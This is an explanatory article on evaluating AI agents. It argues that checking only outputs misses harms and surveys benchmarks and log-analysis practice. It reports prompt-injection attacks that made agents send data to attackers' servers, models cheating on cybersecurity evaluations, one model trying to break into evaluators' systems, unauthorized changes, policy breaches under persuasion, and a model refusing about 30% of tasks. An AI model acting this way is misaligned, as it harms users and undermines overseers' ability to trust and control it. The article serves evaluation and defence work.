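# Harms That Checking an AI System's Output Does Not Reveal

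## What a check of the output can and cannot see

People who evaluate AI systems mostly use output-based evaluation, which means judging a system only by the answer or end state it produces. They set a task, compare the result with the expected one, and report the share of tasks the system got right. This method is good at finding wrong answers but much worse at finding harm done on the way to a right one. Suppose a company wants to black out the names and addresses in a document before sharing it, and two programs return the same correctly redacted file. If one of them also sends the unredacted original to an outside server, comparing the returned files will not reveal it.

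In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around cases of this kind, inspired by a real one. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information on the user's own machine. Another repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, copied the model's description and function but also loaded software that steals information.

Increasingly, an agent chooses between two such programs. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as a web search or an installer. A run (papers often say "trajectory") is everything a system does on one task, from the request to the final answer. The log stores the run's inputs, model text, tool calls, tool replies and grading. Telemetry means measurements taken from the running system, such as time, cost, energy, network connections and the number of tokens. Tokens are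 the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by them. In the redaction case, the log may look ordinary because the agent called a redaction tool and received a redacted file. The connection to the outside server appears only in telemetry. Side channels are measurable by-products of a computation, such as timing or message size, that reveal information about its content.

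"Output" can mean either what an agent writes or the final state of its environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, calls the final state the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the final state therefore catches an agent that claims work it never did, which reading its answer would not.

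### Four kinds of harm behind a correct result

**Broken procedure.** An agent can bypass an authorization step, or tell a customer about a rule that does not exist, and still leave the database correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success: a run that reaches the correct end state while breaking a required procedure. They sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Only writing changes the environment, so a check of the end state cannot detect violations in the other two. The customer may act on false information, the operator has broken its own rules or the law, and the agent may have opened a third party's record without authority. The log contains evidence of the violation, but a reader also needs the rulebook to recognise it.

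Some rules limit how much one agent may tell another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. In the paper's tests of multi-agent systems, private data that the task did not require appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, and in the output, internal messages or shared memory in 68.9%. A check of the output would miss the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about three in five of the runs that leaked. The models date from the GPT-4o generation, and exposure inside a system does not prove that anyone misused the data.

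**Forbidden effects of tools.** A forbidden effect is an event during a run that breaks the task's rules. Xu and colleagues built five into their test programs: an unauthorized network request, a write outside the permitted directory, a read of an unrelated file, a change to metadata and the launch of an unnecessary process. When a program reads an unrelated file, the user loses control of that file, and so do the people named in it, who may never have heard of the system. If the program takes passwords or keys, the operator is harmed too. The evidence is in the machine's network and process records.

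In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. In 423 of 480 runs the agent sent data to the attackers' server, and in 95% of those cases the final answer was harmless and the leak showed only in network requests. In 120 runs on clean pages, the agent never contacted that server. The test used one small model with hardly any protective instructions and placed the secret directly in its context. These conditions favoured the attacker, so the success rate is a poor guide to deployed agents. The 95% figure depends less on how easily the model gave in, because it describes where the evidence appears once an attack has worked.

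**Excess cost and delay.** Resource amplification makes a system use far more tokens, time or energy than a task needs while the answer stays correct. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers so that an agent had to make a long series of wordy calls before it received the ordinary result. In the most extreme case, the model wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, a factor of 658. Across their tests, energy use rose 100 to 560 times. The user or operator pays for the extra tokens, and the long runs slow other customers' work by filling the memory of shared processors. Token counts and timings reveal the attack immediately. The log also contains the long chain of calls, but each call looks like a legitimate step, and the monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried seldom raised an alarm.

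**Leakage through side channels.** Encryption hides the words of an answer as it crosses a network, but an observer can still see the size and timing of the messages and may infer the topic from them. The person harmed is the user or whoever the conversation concerns. Unlike in the other cases, nothing abnormal needs to happen during the run. The agent follows its rules and the tools work correctly, so the log looks like that of any normal run. An evaluator can capture the traffic and measure how much it reveals, but can't tell from the operator's records whether anyone was observing it, because a passive observer leaves no trace there.

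### The non-identifiability result

Xu and colleagues turn the redaction case into a general proposition. Suppose a clean run and a compromised run have the same request, input and output, and the output passes the correctness check, but only the compromised run contains a forbidden effect. An evaluator who sees only the request, input and output will give both runs the same distribution of scores, even if the evaluator decides partly at random. If the two runs are equally likely beforehand, no rule based on the output alone can identify the compromised one with accuracy above 1/2.

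The proof takes one line in the paper and is worth going through more slowly. The evaluator's score is some function of what the evaluator sees, plus perhaps a random draw *u*:

score = *f*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *u*)

The random draw does not depend on which run is under review. Both runs supply the same *q*, *x* and *y*, so the score has the same distribution in both cases. Now let the evaluator turn the score into a verdict, and let *p* be the probability that the verdict is "compromised". This *p* must also be the same for both runs. On the compromised run the evaluator is right with probability *p*, and on the clean run with probability 1 − *p*. With the two runs equally likely, the overall accuracy is

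½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½

whatever *p* may be. Nothing in the argument depends on how *f* works. A more capable LLM judge (a language model used to grade another system's output or log) does no better than a coin, and neither does a panel of human experts.

The equal prior makes the result easy to state, but the evaluator flags compromised runs exactly as often as clean ones whatever fraction π of runs is compromised. The accuracy is then π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*), which can never exceed the larger of π and 1 − π. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because when compromised runs are rare, an evaluator who always answers "clean" is nearly always right but catches none of them.

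### How much the result proves

This argument has very little mathematical content, since it only concludes that an evaluator cannot tell two runs apart if they look identical to it. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, prove a more general version and say that it applies a standard argument from statistics, not a new principle. Their evaluator may also decline to answer. If it abstains with probability *r*, then in at least one of the two situations it makes the wrong decision with probability at least (1 − *r*)/2. For example, an evaluator that abstains 20% of the time still has an error rate of at least 40% in one of them.

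Their version applies to whatever record the evaluator has, which need not be an output. In the redaction case, if a log leaves out network connections, the honest redactor and the thieving one can produce identical logs. Even a careful reader of those logs can't tell the two apart, just as a reader of the files can't. The proposition therefore gives no general reason to prefer logs to outputs. The better record to check is whichever one differs between the clean run and the harmful one, and that depends on the harm.

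How much this matters in practice depends on how often such pairs occur, which neither paper estimates. Counts of malicious add-ons give a first idea. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. One was described as a calculator but contained a script that opens the user's machine to an attacker. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases in a collection called Wild-Skills-150K, or roughly one in 400 if the name reflects its size, and 89.8% of those cases involved data theft. Both rates are far below the 50% that an equal prior assumes. However, these counts cover published packages and do not measure how often people run them, and Liu, Chen and colleagues do not establish how many of the 157 do their advertised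 job correctly. Their count is probably also too low, because they tested in a sandbox only the 4,287 skills that an initial scan had flagged.

Without any attacker the rates look much higher, though the faults are mostly milder. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,904 of 31,135 runs that passed their tasks (9.33%) as anomalous in process, for instance because the agent ignored an error or wrote to an outside system before settling an ambiguity. The labels disagreed with human judgement on 6.7% of a sample of 300 runs, which is close to the rate being measured, so the 9.33% is a rough figure. Cao and colleagues, who applied stricter rules to customer-service tasks and used an LLM judge, classed between 27% and 78% of successes as corrupt. These shares bear directly on the proposition when a task has a single correct end state and the evaluator checks only that state,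 because the evaluator then cannot distinguish a flawed pass from a clean one.

The bound is looser for free text, because two written answers rarely match word for word and compromised runs may read a little differently on average. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and compromised outputs, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible accuracy under an equal prior is then ½ + *d*/2. The experiment by Lan and colleagues suggests how small the gain over guessing can be. If the 5% of successful attacks that were not silent always showed in the answer, and clean runs never looked like them, a perfect reader of answers would be right 52.5% of the time on an even mix of clean and compromised runs.

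Testing on more inputs may not help much either. Xu and colleagues ran their programs on a fixed set of inputs and claim that they are equivalent only on those inputs. A clumsy imitation might well fail on a document outside the set, but an attacker can copy the whole honest program and add one network request, and that version will return the right file every time.

### What changes when the evaluator sees more

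The proposition no longer applies once the evaluator sees anything that differs between the two runs. Xu and colleagues use "hidden" to mean only that an effect is absent from the returned file. The effect is still visible in the program's source code and in the record of what the program did. Their own scoring uses a separate record of which program ran and what events followed, which is enough to establish whether a hidden effect occurred in their sandbox.

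The evidence an evaluator needs beyond the output depends on whether the effect lasts. Of the five forbidden effects in their tests, a stray write and a metadata change persist after the run, so comparing the whole disk before and after would find them, provided the comparison covers more than the output folder. A network request, a read of an unrelated file and a short-lived process may leave the final state unchanged, so an evaluator has to record events as they happen to catch them. Recent security benchmarks do this. *AgentCanary* (2026) attaches process events, file changes and network activity to each tool call, and *EvoRiskBench* (2026) combines the run with independently collected events and the final state. *EvoRiskBench* counts an attack as successful only when the evidence confirms that the harmful effect took place. Better evidence can therefore raise a measured harm rate by revealing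 effects the output does not show, or lower it by excluding agents that only agreed to a malicious instruction.

An evaluator can see that an event happened without knowing whether it was forbidden. A redaction tool that works locally should not contact a server, but a translation tool may have to. The evaluator therefore needs the task's rules as well as the record, and evaluators with different records and rules disagree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 runs. On one cancellation task, the benchmark's own scoring gave a fail, an LLM judge gave a pass, and a check of when the agent committed to the action found that it had acted too early.

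### Absent harms and untested defects

Testing the redacted file, however thoroughly, cannot show where the original went. Many complaints about output-based evaluation, however, concern faults that are in the output but that nobody tested for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Code that passes its tests but is still vulnerable to attack is another example. The non-identifiability result does not apply to either case, because the defect is in the delivered code, where a better test or a more patient reviewer could find it.

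Kirgis and colleagues describe two agents that give their evaluators the same honest answer, though only one of them considered deceiving the evaluators first. Only a record of the reasoning could tell the two agents apart.

A check of the output can reveal some cases of corrupt success but not others. An evaluator who reads the conversation can catch an agent misstating the refund policy to a customer, even without seeing the agent's tool use. But if the agent opens a record without authorization and never mentions it, the conversation and the database can both be free of errors.

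## The case for judging results alone

A customer who asks an agent to change a flight wants a seat on the right plane and seldom cares which database queries the agent ran to get it. Most agent benchmarks follow the same reasoning. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making such benchmarks harder, states that "correctness must be determined by the resulting world state". Kirgis and colleagues, who reject this view, give its bluntest version as "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown a capability, and evaluators should not dictate how it works. Separate evaluations can test for dangers such as costly actions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark must predict behaviour in use, but the argument for judging results goes beyond the slogan.

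### Valid routes that nobody foresaw

The simplest way to grade a run is to compare the agent's steps with one recorded correct solution. This penalizes an agent that reaches the same result another way, for example by finding a customer by email address instead of order number. Anthropic found such checks "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Its guide recommends that evaluators "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Similarly, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) keeps strict step checks for simple tasks with one best solution, but warns that on complex tasks a model may take an "unexpected but entirely correct path". For the same reason, the tests in *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, check the final state and ignore the sequence of commands.

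Even *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes evaluating runs stage by stage, acknowledges in its discussion of earlier work that matching a single path "inherently penalizes" legitimate strategies. Recording more solutions only partly helps. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, researchers merged several human demonstrations into a map of screens and actions. An agent's action counts as valid only if it appears on the map, so a good route that no demonstrator took still fails. A task with ten steps that can come in any order has more than 3.6 million correct sequences, too many for any set of demonstrations to cover.

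The problem should get worse as agents improve, since a capable agent is more likely than a weak one to find a route the designer missed. Anthropic cites Claude Opus 4.5, which found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking task. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. But the example is an awkward one for the case for judging results alone, because the task came from the successor to τ-bench, a benchmark that scores mainly the final state of a database, and a result check that accepts only one ending can also penalise an inventive solution. The airline might also disagree that using the loophole was a better result.

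The existence of many valid routes to a good result is a strong argument against prescribing a path, but a much weaker one against checking a run for specific faults. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) used an LLM judge instructed to ignore how closely a solution resembled the reference and to look for real defects, such as a step that needs information the agent does not yet have. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, its verdicts agreed with human ones on 92.6% of 54 valid alternatives, close to its overall rate of 92.2%. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers can check runs for faults without penalizing unusual solutions. A rule such as "do not open other customers' records" also excludes very few routes.

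### Cheap and repeatable checks

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) made the practical case for judging results alone when they built *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The same task can produce very different conversations, and judging each one would often require people, who are slow and disagree with one another. The researchers therefore wrote each task so that the company's policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final database. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that agents rarely or never solved. Grading an attempt then only meant comparing the final database with the expected one and searching the agent's replies for the required facts, so anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same verdict.

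Cheap grading matters because agents are inconsistent, and measuring consistency takes many attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of more than 180,000 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Having people review that many attempts would be impractical, and having a language model review them would be expensive and add a new source of error.

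Checking the end state can also reveal more than a quick look at the run. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. A reviewer who checked only that the tool calls were valid and the reply was plausible would have passed them.

Such checks can themselves be wrong. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in its command-line benchmark. In one, the instructions specified one database language but the tests required another. Eight allowed too little computing for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, which shows that limits on computing can also penalise a good approach. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After a researcher fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

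These mistakes are in code and instructions that other people can inspect, and correcting a mistake once fixes it for every later run, whereas an LLM judge may give a different verdict each time it reads the same log. Someone still has to find the mistakes, and Anthropic advises evaluators to read logs to see whether the agent went wrong or the grader rejected a valid solution. The logs are then used to check the grader, and the agent's score can still depend on results alone.

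### Widening the result

The best defense of judging results alone is that evaluators have defined the result too narrowly. Yao and colleagues admitted that passing their check might be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. A result can include everything that is different after the run, and several newer benchmarks come close to this definition.

*OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps for testing agents, gives the grader the complete state of the apps and requires all of it to match the target. It does not require the agent to follow a particular route because, as the paper remarks, "many roads lead to Rome." It checks more than the requested change because an agent can buy the requested flight and also submit the user's card details to a third party.

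Li and colleagues specify both the changes a task requires and the changes it forbids. Their verdict is a product of separate checks,

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

where each *c* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. One extra refund or one missing record therefore fails the whole task, whatever route the agent took. In 30 of the tasks they also check properties of the final reply, including confidentiality.

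**A harm that the wider check catches.** Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a recurring series, and the agent cancels the meeting and then the entire series. A check that asks whether the meeting is gone will pass this run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, uses a case like this to explain its grading. For each task the researchers specify the set *A* of changes that the user has authorized, together with a few routine bookkeeping changes. If *W* is the set of changes the agent actually made, the damage is whatever lies in *W* but not in *A*:

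damage = *W* \ *A*

Here *W* contains two cancellations and *A* contains only one, so the other cancellation, that of the series, counts as damage. The grader takes *W* from the record of tool calls, but comparing the calendar before and after would also have shown the damage.

On tasks with clear instructions, the wider check found unauthorized changes in 4.1% of the runs that met the user's goal. The paper's headline figure of 12.8% also includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. The wider check also separates models that look alike on a narrow one. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

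Cost can also be an outcome. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) judges success from the end state, then compares the number of tool calls and the cost of execution with those of a reference solution. An agent can take a different route from the reference without losing marks if the cost is the same. A score of this kind would expose resource amplification, and the evaluator would need only the total cost, without having to read the run.

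It is harder to write a complete set of separate tests for harmful actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong, such as an agent adding an item to the shopping cart that the user never requested. It concludes that catching such actions takes a dedicated pass over the run. A full comparison of states partly solves this problem because it flags every change that is not on the permitted list, so the evaluator only needs to know what is allowed. That works for a test database, but on the open web an agent can change systems that the evaluator cannot copy.

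**It cannot catch some leaks.** Suppose a user asks for a summary of a customer's file. The agent reads the file, sends a copy to an outside server through an ordinary web request, and returns an accurate summary. As in the redaction case, the leak leaves no change behind, so *W* and the damage are both empty. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes comparing the changes an agent made with the changes a person approved, and lists this kind of leak among the failures the comparison misses.

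A defender can again widen the definition of a result, this time to include network traffic. In a test, the evaluator may control the receiving end. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026), a study of phone agents that carry private data from one app to another, confirms a leak by checking the malicious app's own records, and scores it separately from the user's task. The data's arrival is then part of the final state. Outside a test, though, the attacker controls the receiving server, so the operator has to record the connection as it happens. An evaluator who counts such events as results has accepted monitoring of the run, and keeps only the original view's preference for scoring effects over steps.

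That preference is reasonable, but it leaves out rules about permission and order. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. The final database and the network connections are the same either way, and the cost is nearly the same. Despite its general advice, Anthropic's guide includes such a rule in its sample test for a refund, which requires a call to the identity-verification tool as well as the correct final state.

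### Security repairs that pass their tests

The widened result still depends on how well the evaluator examines what the agent delivered. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied code repairs that passed their tests but remained open to attack. Seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, each attempted the same 150 Python tasks, drawn from a collection of insecure code examples and a collection of real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. This produced 1,030 usable runs.

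Each patch first had to be valid code and pass the available functional tests. The researchers then applied a security scanner and a scoring rule that looks for risky combinations, such as outside input reaching a command that can run programs. This left 252 suspicious patches. Manual review confirmed that 170 of them were insecure, including 39 with a partial defence. The researchers rated 22 of the 170 as critical. In 82 cases the agent had left out a necessary protection, and in 36 it had added one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, the repair introduced a new vulnerability.

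In one task, the code built a system command from outside input, which let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests contained only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the 1,030 runs, but this figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in this way, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to explore particular kinds of failure. The runs also include patches that failed the functional tests, so the share among passing patches must be at least 16.5% and is probably higher. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, which may do better. The researchers also looked for weaknesses in the code without attacking the running programs.

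Bai and colleagues argue that more test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate these failures, and that evaluation needs criteria for security as well as function. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary functional tests, but it gives little support to the idea that evaluators must watch the run. The scanner, the scoring rule and the human reviewer all found the weaknesses in the patch itself. A test with a hostile input would probably have exposed the dangerous call in the example. A small number of such tests might also catch many of the failures, because 107 of the 170 came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness.

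The study does support counting more than the repaired file as part of the result. Of the 52 newly introduced vulnerabilities, 32 were in configuration, and some frameworks produced settings and build files that the task had not asked for. A check of the repaired file alone would miss them. Nine other cases depended on how someone would later deploy the code, and a record of the run would not settle those either.

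The researchers did need the runs to trace how a fault arose. In one task, a planning agent did not require that users' file paths stay inside a safe folder. A coding agent followed the plan, and a reviewing agent approved the patch after checking only that it worked. That history would help a developer improve the system, but an evaluator could reject the patch without it.

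## The case for reading the whole run

A benchmark score is harder to take at face value than a single patch, because people use it to predict whether the agent can do similar tasks, whether it will be useful at work and whether it is safe to release. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups argued that such predictions are not credible without log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. They add that log analysis is not sufficient on its own.

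### Three ways a score can mislead

A score may misstate what the agent can do. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which an agent must find a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting or examining software. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old logs with a language model and found that GPT-5 had solved challenges by finding walkthroughs or flags online in three cases, and o3 in one. Four cases hardly change a score, but attempts to cheat are much more common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as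 14.1%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, to make sure that cheating has not raised them.

Scores can also be too low. Wynne and Ududec examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). One model refused about 30% of its tasks by using the tool meant for submitting answers, as Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues recount in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Pass rates count such refusals as failed attempts.

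Even an accurate measure of capability may not predict how well a system works in real use. Kirgis and colleagues' example, the finding about rejected SWE-bench solutions, comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. METR adjusted for this and still concluded that roughly half of the passing patches would be rejected. Those faults are in the delivered code, but another example in Kirgis and colleagues' paper depends more on logs. Web agents often get stuck at pop-ups and at tests meant to keep out bots. A log that shows where they stopped helps an evaluator predict how they would do on sites without those obstacles.

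The third threat is that a good score can conceal dangerous actions. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A failing score can also conceal dangerous actions, because a pass rate records only that the task was not solved. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

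### What a log must contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including the task, its rules, the available tools and any standing instructions from the developer. Execution covers each step the agent takes, including its reasoning, its tool calls, the replies to them and any errors. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, which should include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision.

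A reader needs the inputs to tell whether the agent broke a rule. CAISI had told agents in one hacking benchmark not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. After it rewrote this and other instructions, its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) may each add instructions.

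The log should include error messages because the agent reads them too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety benchmark whose error messages contained a folder named "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

The reasoning is the hardest part to obtain, even for an evaluator who keeps careful logs. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

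### Four principles for reading logs

The first principle is to decide what the analysis should establish, because this determines how much evidence it needs. If the aim is to learn whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. False alarms are easy to dismiss by hand, so the search should miss as little as possible. An analysis that relates a behaviour to success needs accurate labels both for runs that show the behaviour and for runs that don't.

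The aim also determines how many runs to read. Mohl and colleagues estimate that ruling out a fault present in 5% of runs takes about 75 runs for a person who catches 80% of cases, and about 120 for an automated reader that catches half. These numbers follow from a short calculation. If a share *v* of runs contains the fault and the reader catches it with probability *s*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* runs is

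(1 − *v* · *s*)ⁿ

With *v* = 0.05, this falls just below 5% at both of their figures. If a fault occurs in one run in a thousand, the person would have to read about 3,700 runs, which is why evaluators use automated readers for rare and serious harms.

Next, the evaluator should check that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. Someone looking for skilful intermediate steps may need only the record of the execution. A reader needs the agent's full instructions to judge whether it cheated, and the result of every run to relate a behaviour to success.

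The third principle is to check the labels against human judgement. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples and narrowing the question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. People then label runs that were not used to write the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the automated ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) adds practical advice. CAISI began with reviewers designed to flag too much, including every internet search, and then removed the false alarms. It also used several models and treated their disagreements as a sign that the rules were unclear. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to also check a sample of unflagged runs to find what the scanner missed. They also prefer that the human labellers not see the automated verdicts.

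The last principle is to relate the labels to outcomes. An evaluator should first count how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. CAISI found that all the models it examined had tried to guess flags on Cybench, but no guess ever succeeded, so guessing had not inflated the scores. (For an evaluator concerned with safety, failed attempts still matter.) The evaluator can then calculate a risk ratio:

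risk ratio = P(success | behaviour) / P(success | no behaviour)

A ratio above 1 does not prove that the behaviour helps. The ratio may also fall below 1 for a helpful behaviour, for instance if agents write their own tests mainly on hard tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend controlling statistically for the task and the model, and they advise against causal claims without an experiment.

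### The τ-Bench Airline case

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that mainly compares final databases. In each of the 50 airline tasks, a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow the airline's policy. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The score they used is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts task *i* a total of *nᵢ* times and succeeds *cᵢ* times, the estimate over *T* tasks is

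pass^5 = (1/*T*) · Σᵢ C(*cᵢ*, 5) / C(*nᵢ*, 5)

where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of five attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts gets C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or about 22%, for that task. The measure is severe because a customer-service agent that is right four times out of five is still unreliable.

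The researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse. They used these to write a rubric for telling agent errors from benchmark errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rubric with Docent, a log-reading tool from Transluce, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the agent's policy, for example by requiring a change of destination that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and in some of these the simulated customer departed from its script. The other eight had database or grading faults, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. After the researchers removed these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

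Since the researchers removed exactly half the tasks, those tasks must have averaged 1.6%. They had used low success rates to find suspect tasks, so removing them was almost bound to raise the average, and the increase is only as reliable as the judgement that the tasks were faulty. That judgement has some independent support from a team at Amazon, which had already reviewed the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25 removed.

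The correction also misses tasks on which agents pass when they should fail, because the rubric covers only failed runs. Cao and colleagues counted corrupt successes of this kind in customer-service tasks. The 40.0% is a fairer estimate of how often agents reach the expected result, but it may still overstate how often they follow the policy.

The second part of the study tested how agents respond to customers who want an exception. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

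An improper refund changes the database, so the original check would already have failed most of these runs. The log shows why they failed. An agent that wrongly refuses a customer and one that gives away money both score zero, although an airline would see them very differently. A wider check of the end state could count the improper refunds, but only the conversation shows whether the agent gave them under pressure. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are enough to show that pass^5 does not measure resistance to persuasion, though they are weak evidence for the paper's prediction that some models would "degrade catastrophically" in use.

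### Objections and replies

One objection is that evaluators should build better benchmarks, which would make log analysis unnecessary. Much of the τ-bench evidence fits this view. Comparing the expected answers with the policy would have revealed the nine contradictions without logs. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit of a science benchmark that found 83.3% of the flaws without full transcripts and 91.7% with them, a useful but modest gain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also observes that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

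A flawed benchmark is also good enough for some purposes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that correcting Terminal-Bench raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958). A buyer who only wants to know which agent is best would have lost little by using the old version, but someone deciding whether an agent has reached a dangerous level of skill needs an accurate absolute score.

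Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and experience supports them. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* now requires logs for every passing attempt and has a judge agent read them. In several attempts, one agent had downloaded the solution and placed it in its own instructions, so Terminal-Bench changed those scores to zero. Once evaluators know about a shortcut, they can often block it, as CAISI did by taking its coding tests offline. The reply therefore shows that someone must read logs whenever a new model or benchmark appears, but not that someone must read every run.

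Kirgis and colleagues also challenge the view that only outcomes matter by asking whether a success would survive a change of scaffold or environment. This is a good question when the agent succeeded by using a shortcut that exists only in the test. For example, an agent that fixes an old bug by copying the later official fix couldn't do the same for a new bug, which has no official fix yet. But if the shortcut would also be available at work and breaks no rule, using it is part of the agent's capability, and finding it in the log is no reason to mark the agent down.

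A more practical objection is that long logs need LLM judges, which make mistakes and cost money. The researchers reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is easier than completing the task. This is plausible for simple behaviours. A scanner that Dubois and colleagues built to detect refusals scored 0.998 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested on subtler benchmark flaws scored between 0.14 and 0.74. In the airline study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 faulty ones. A person who checked only those 33 would have missed one faulty task and saved only a third of the reading. The saving would be much larger if the fault were rare.

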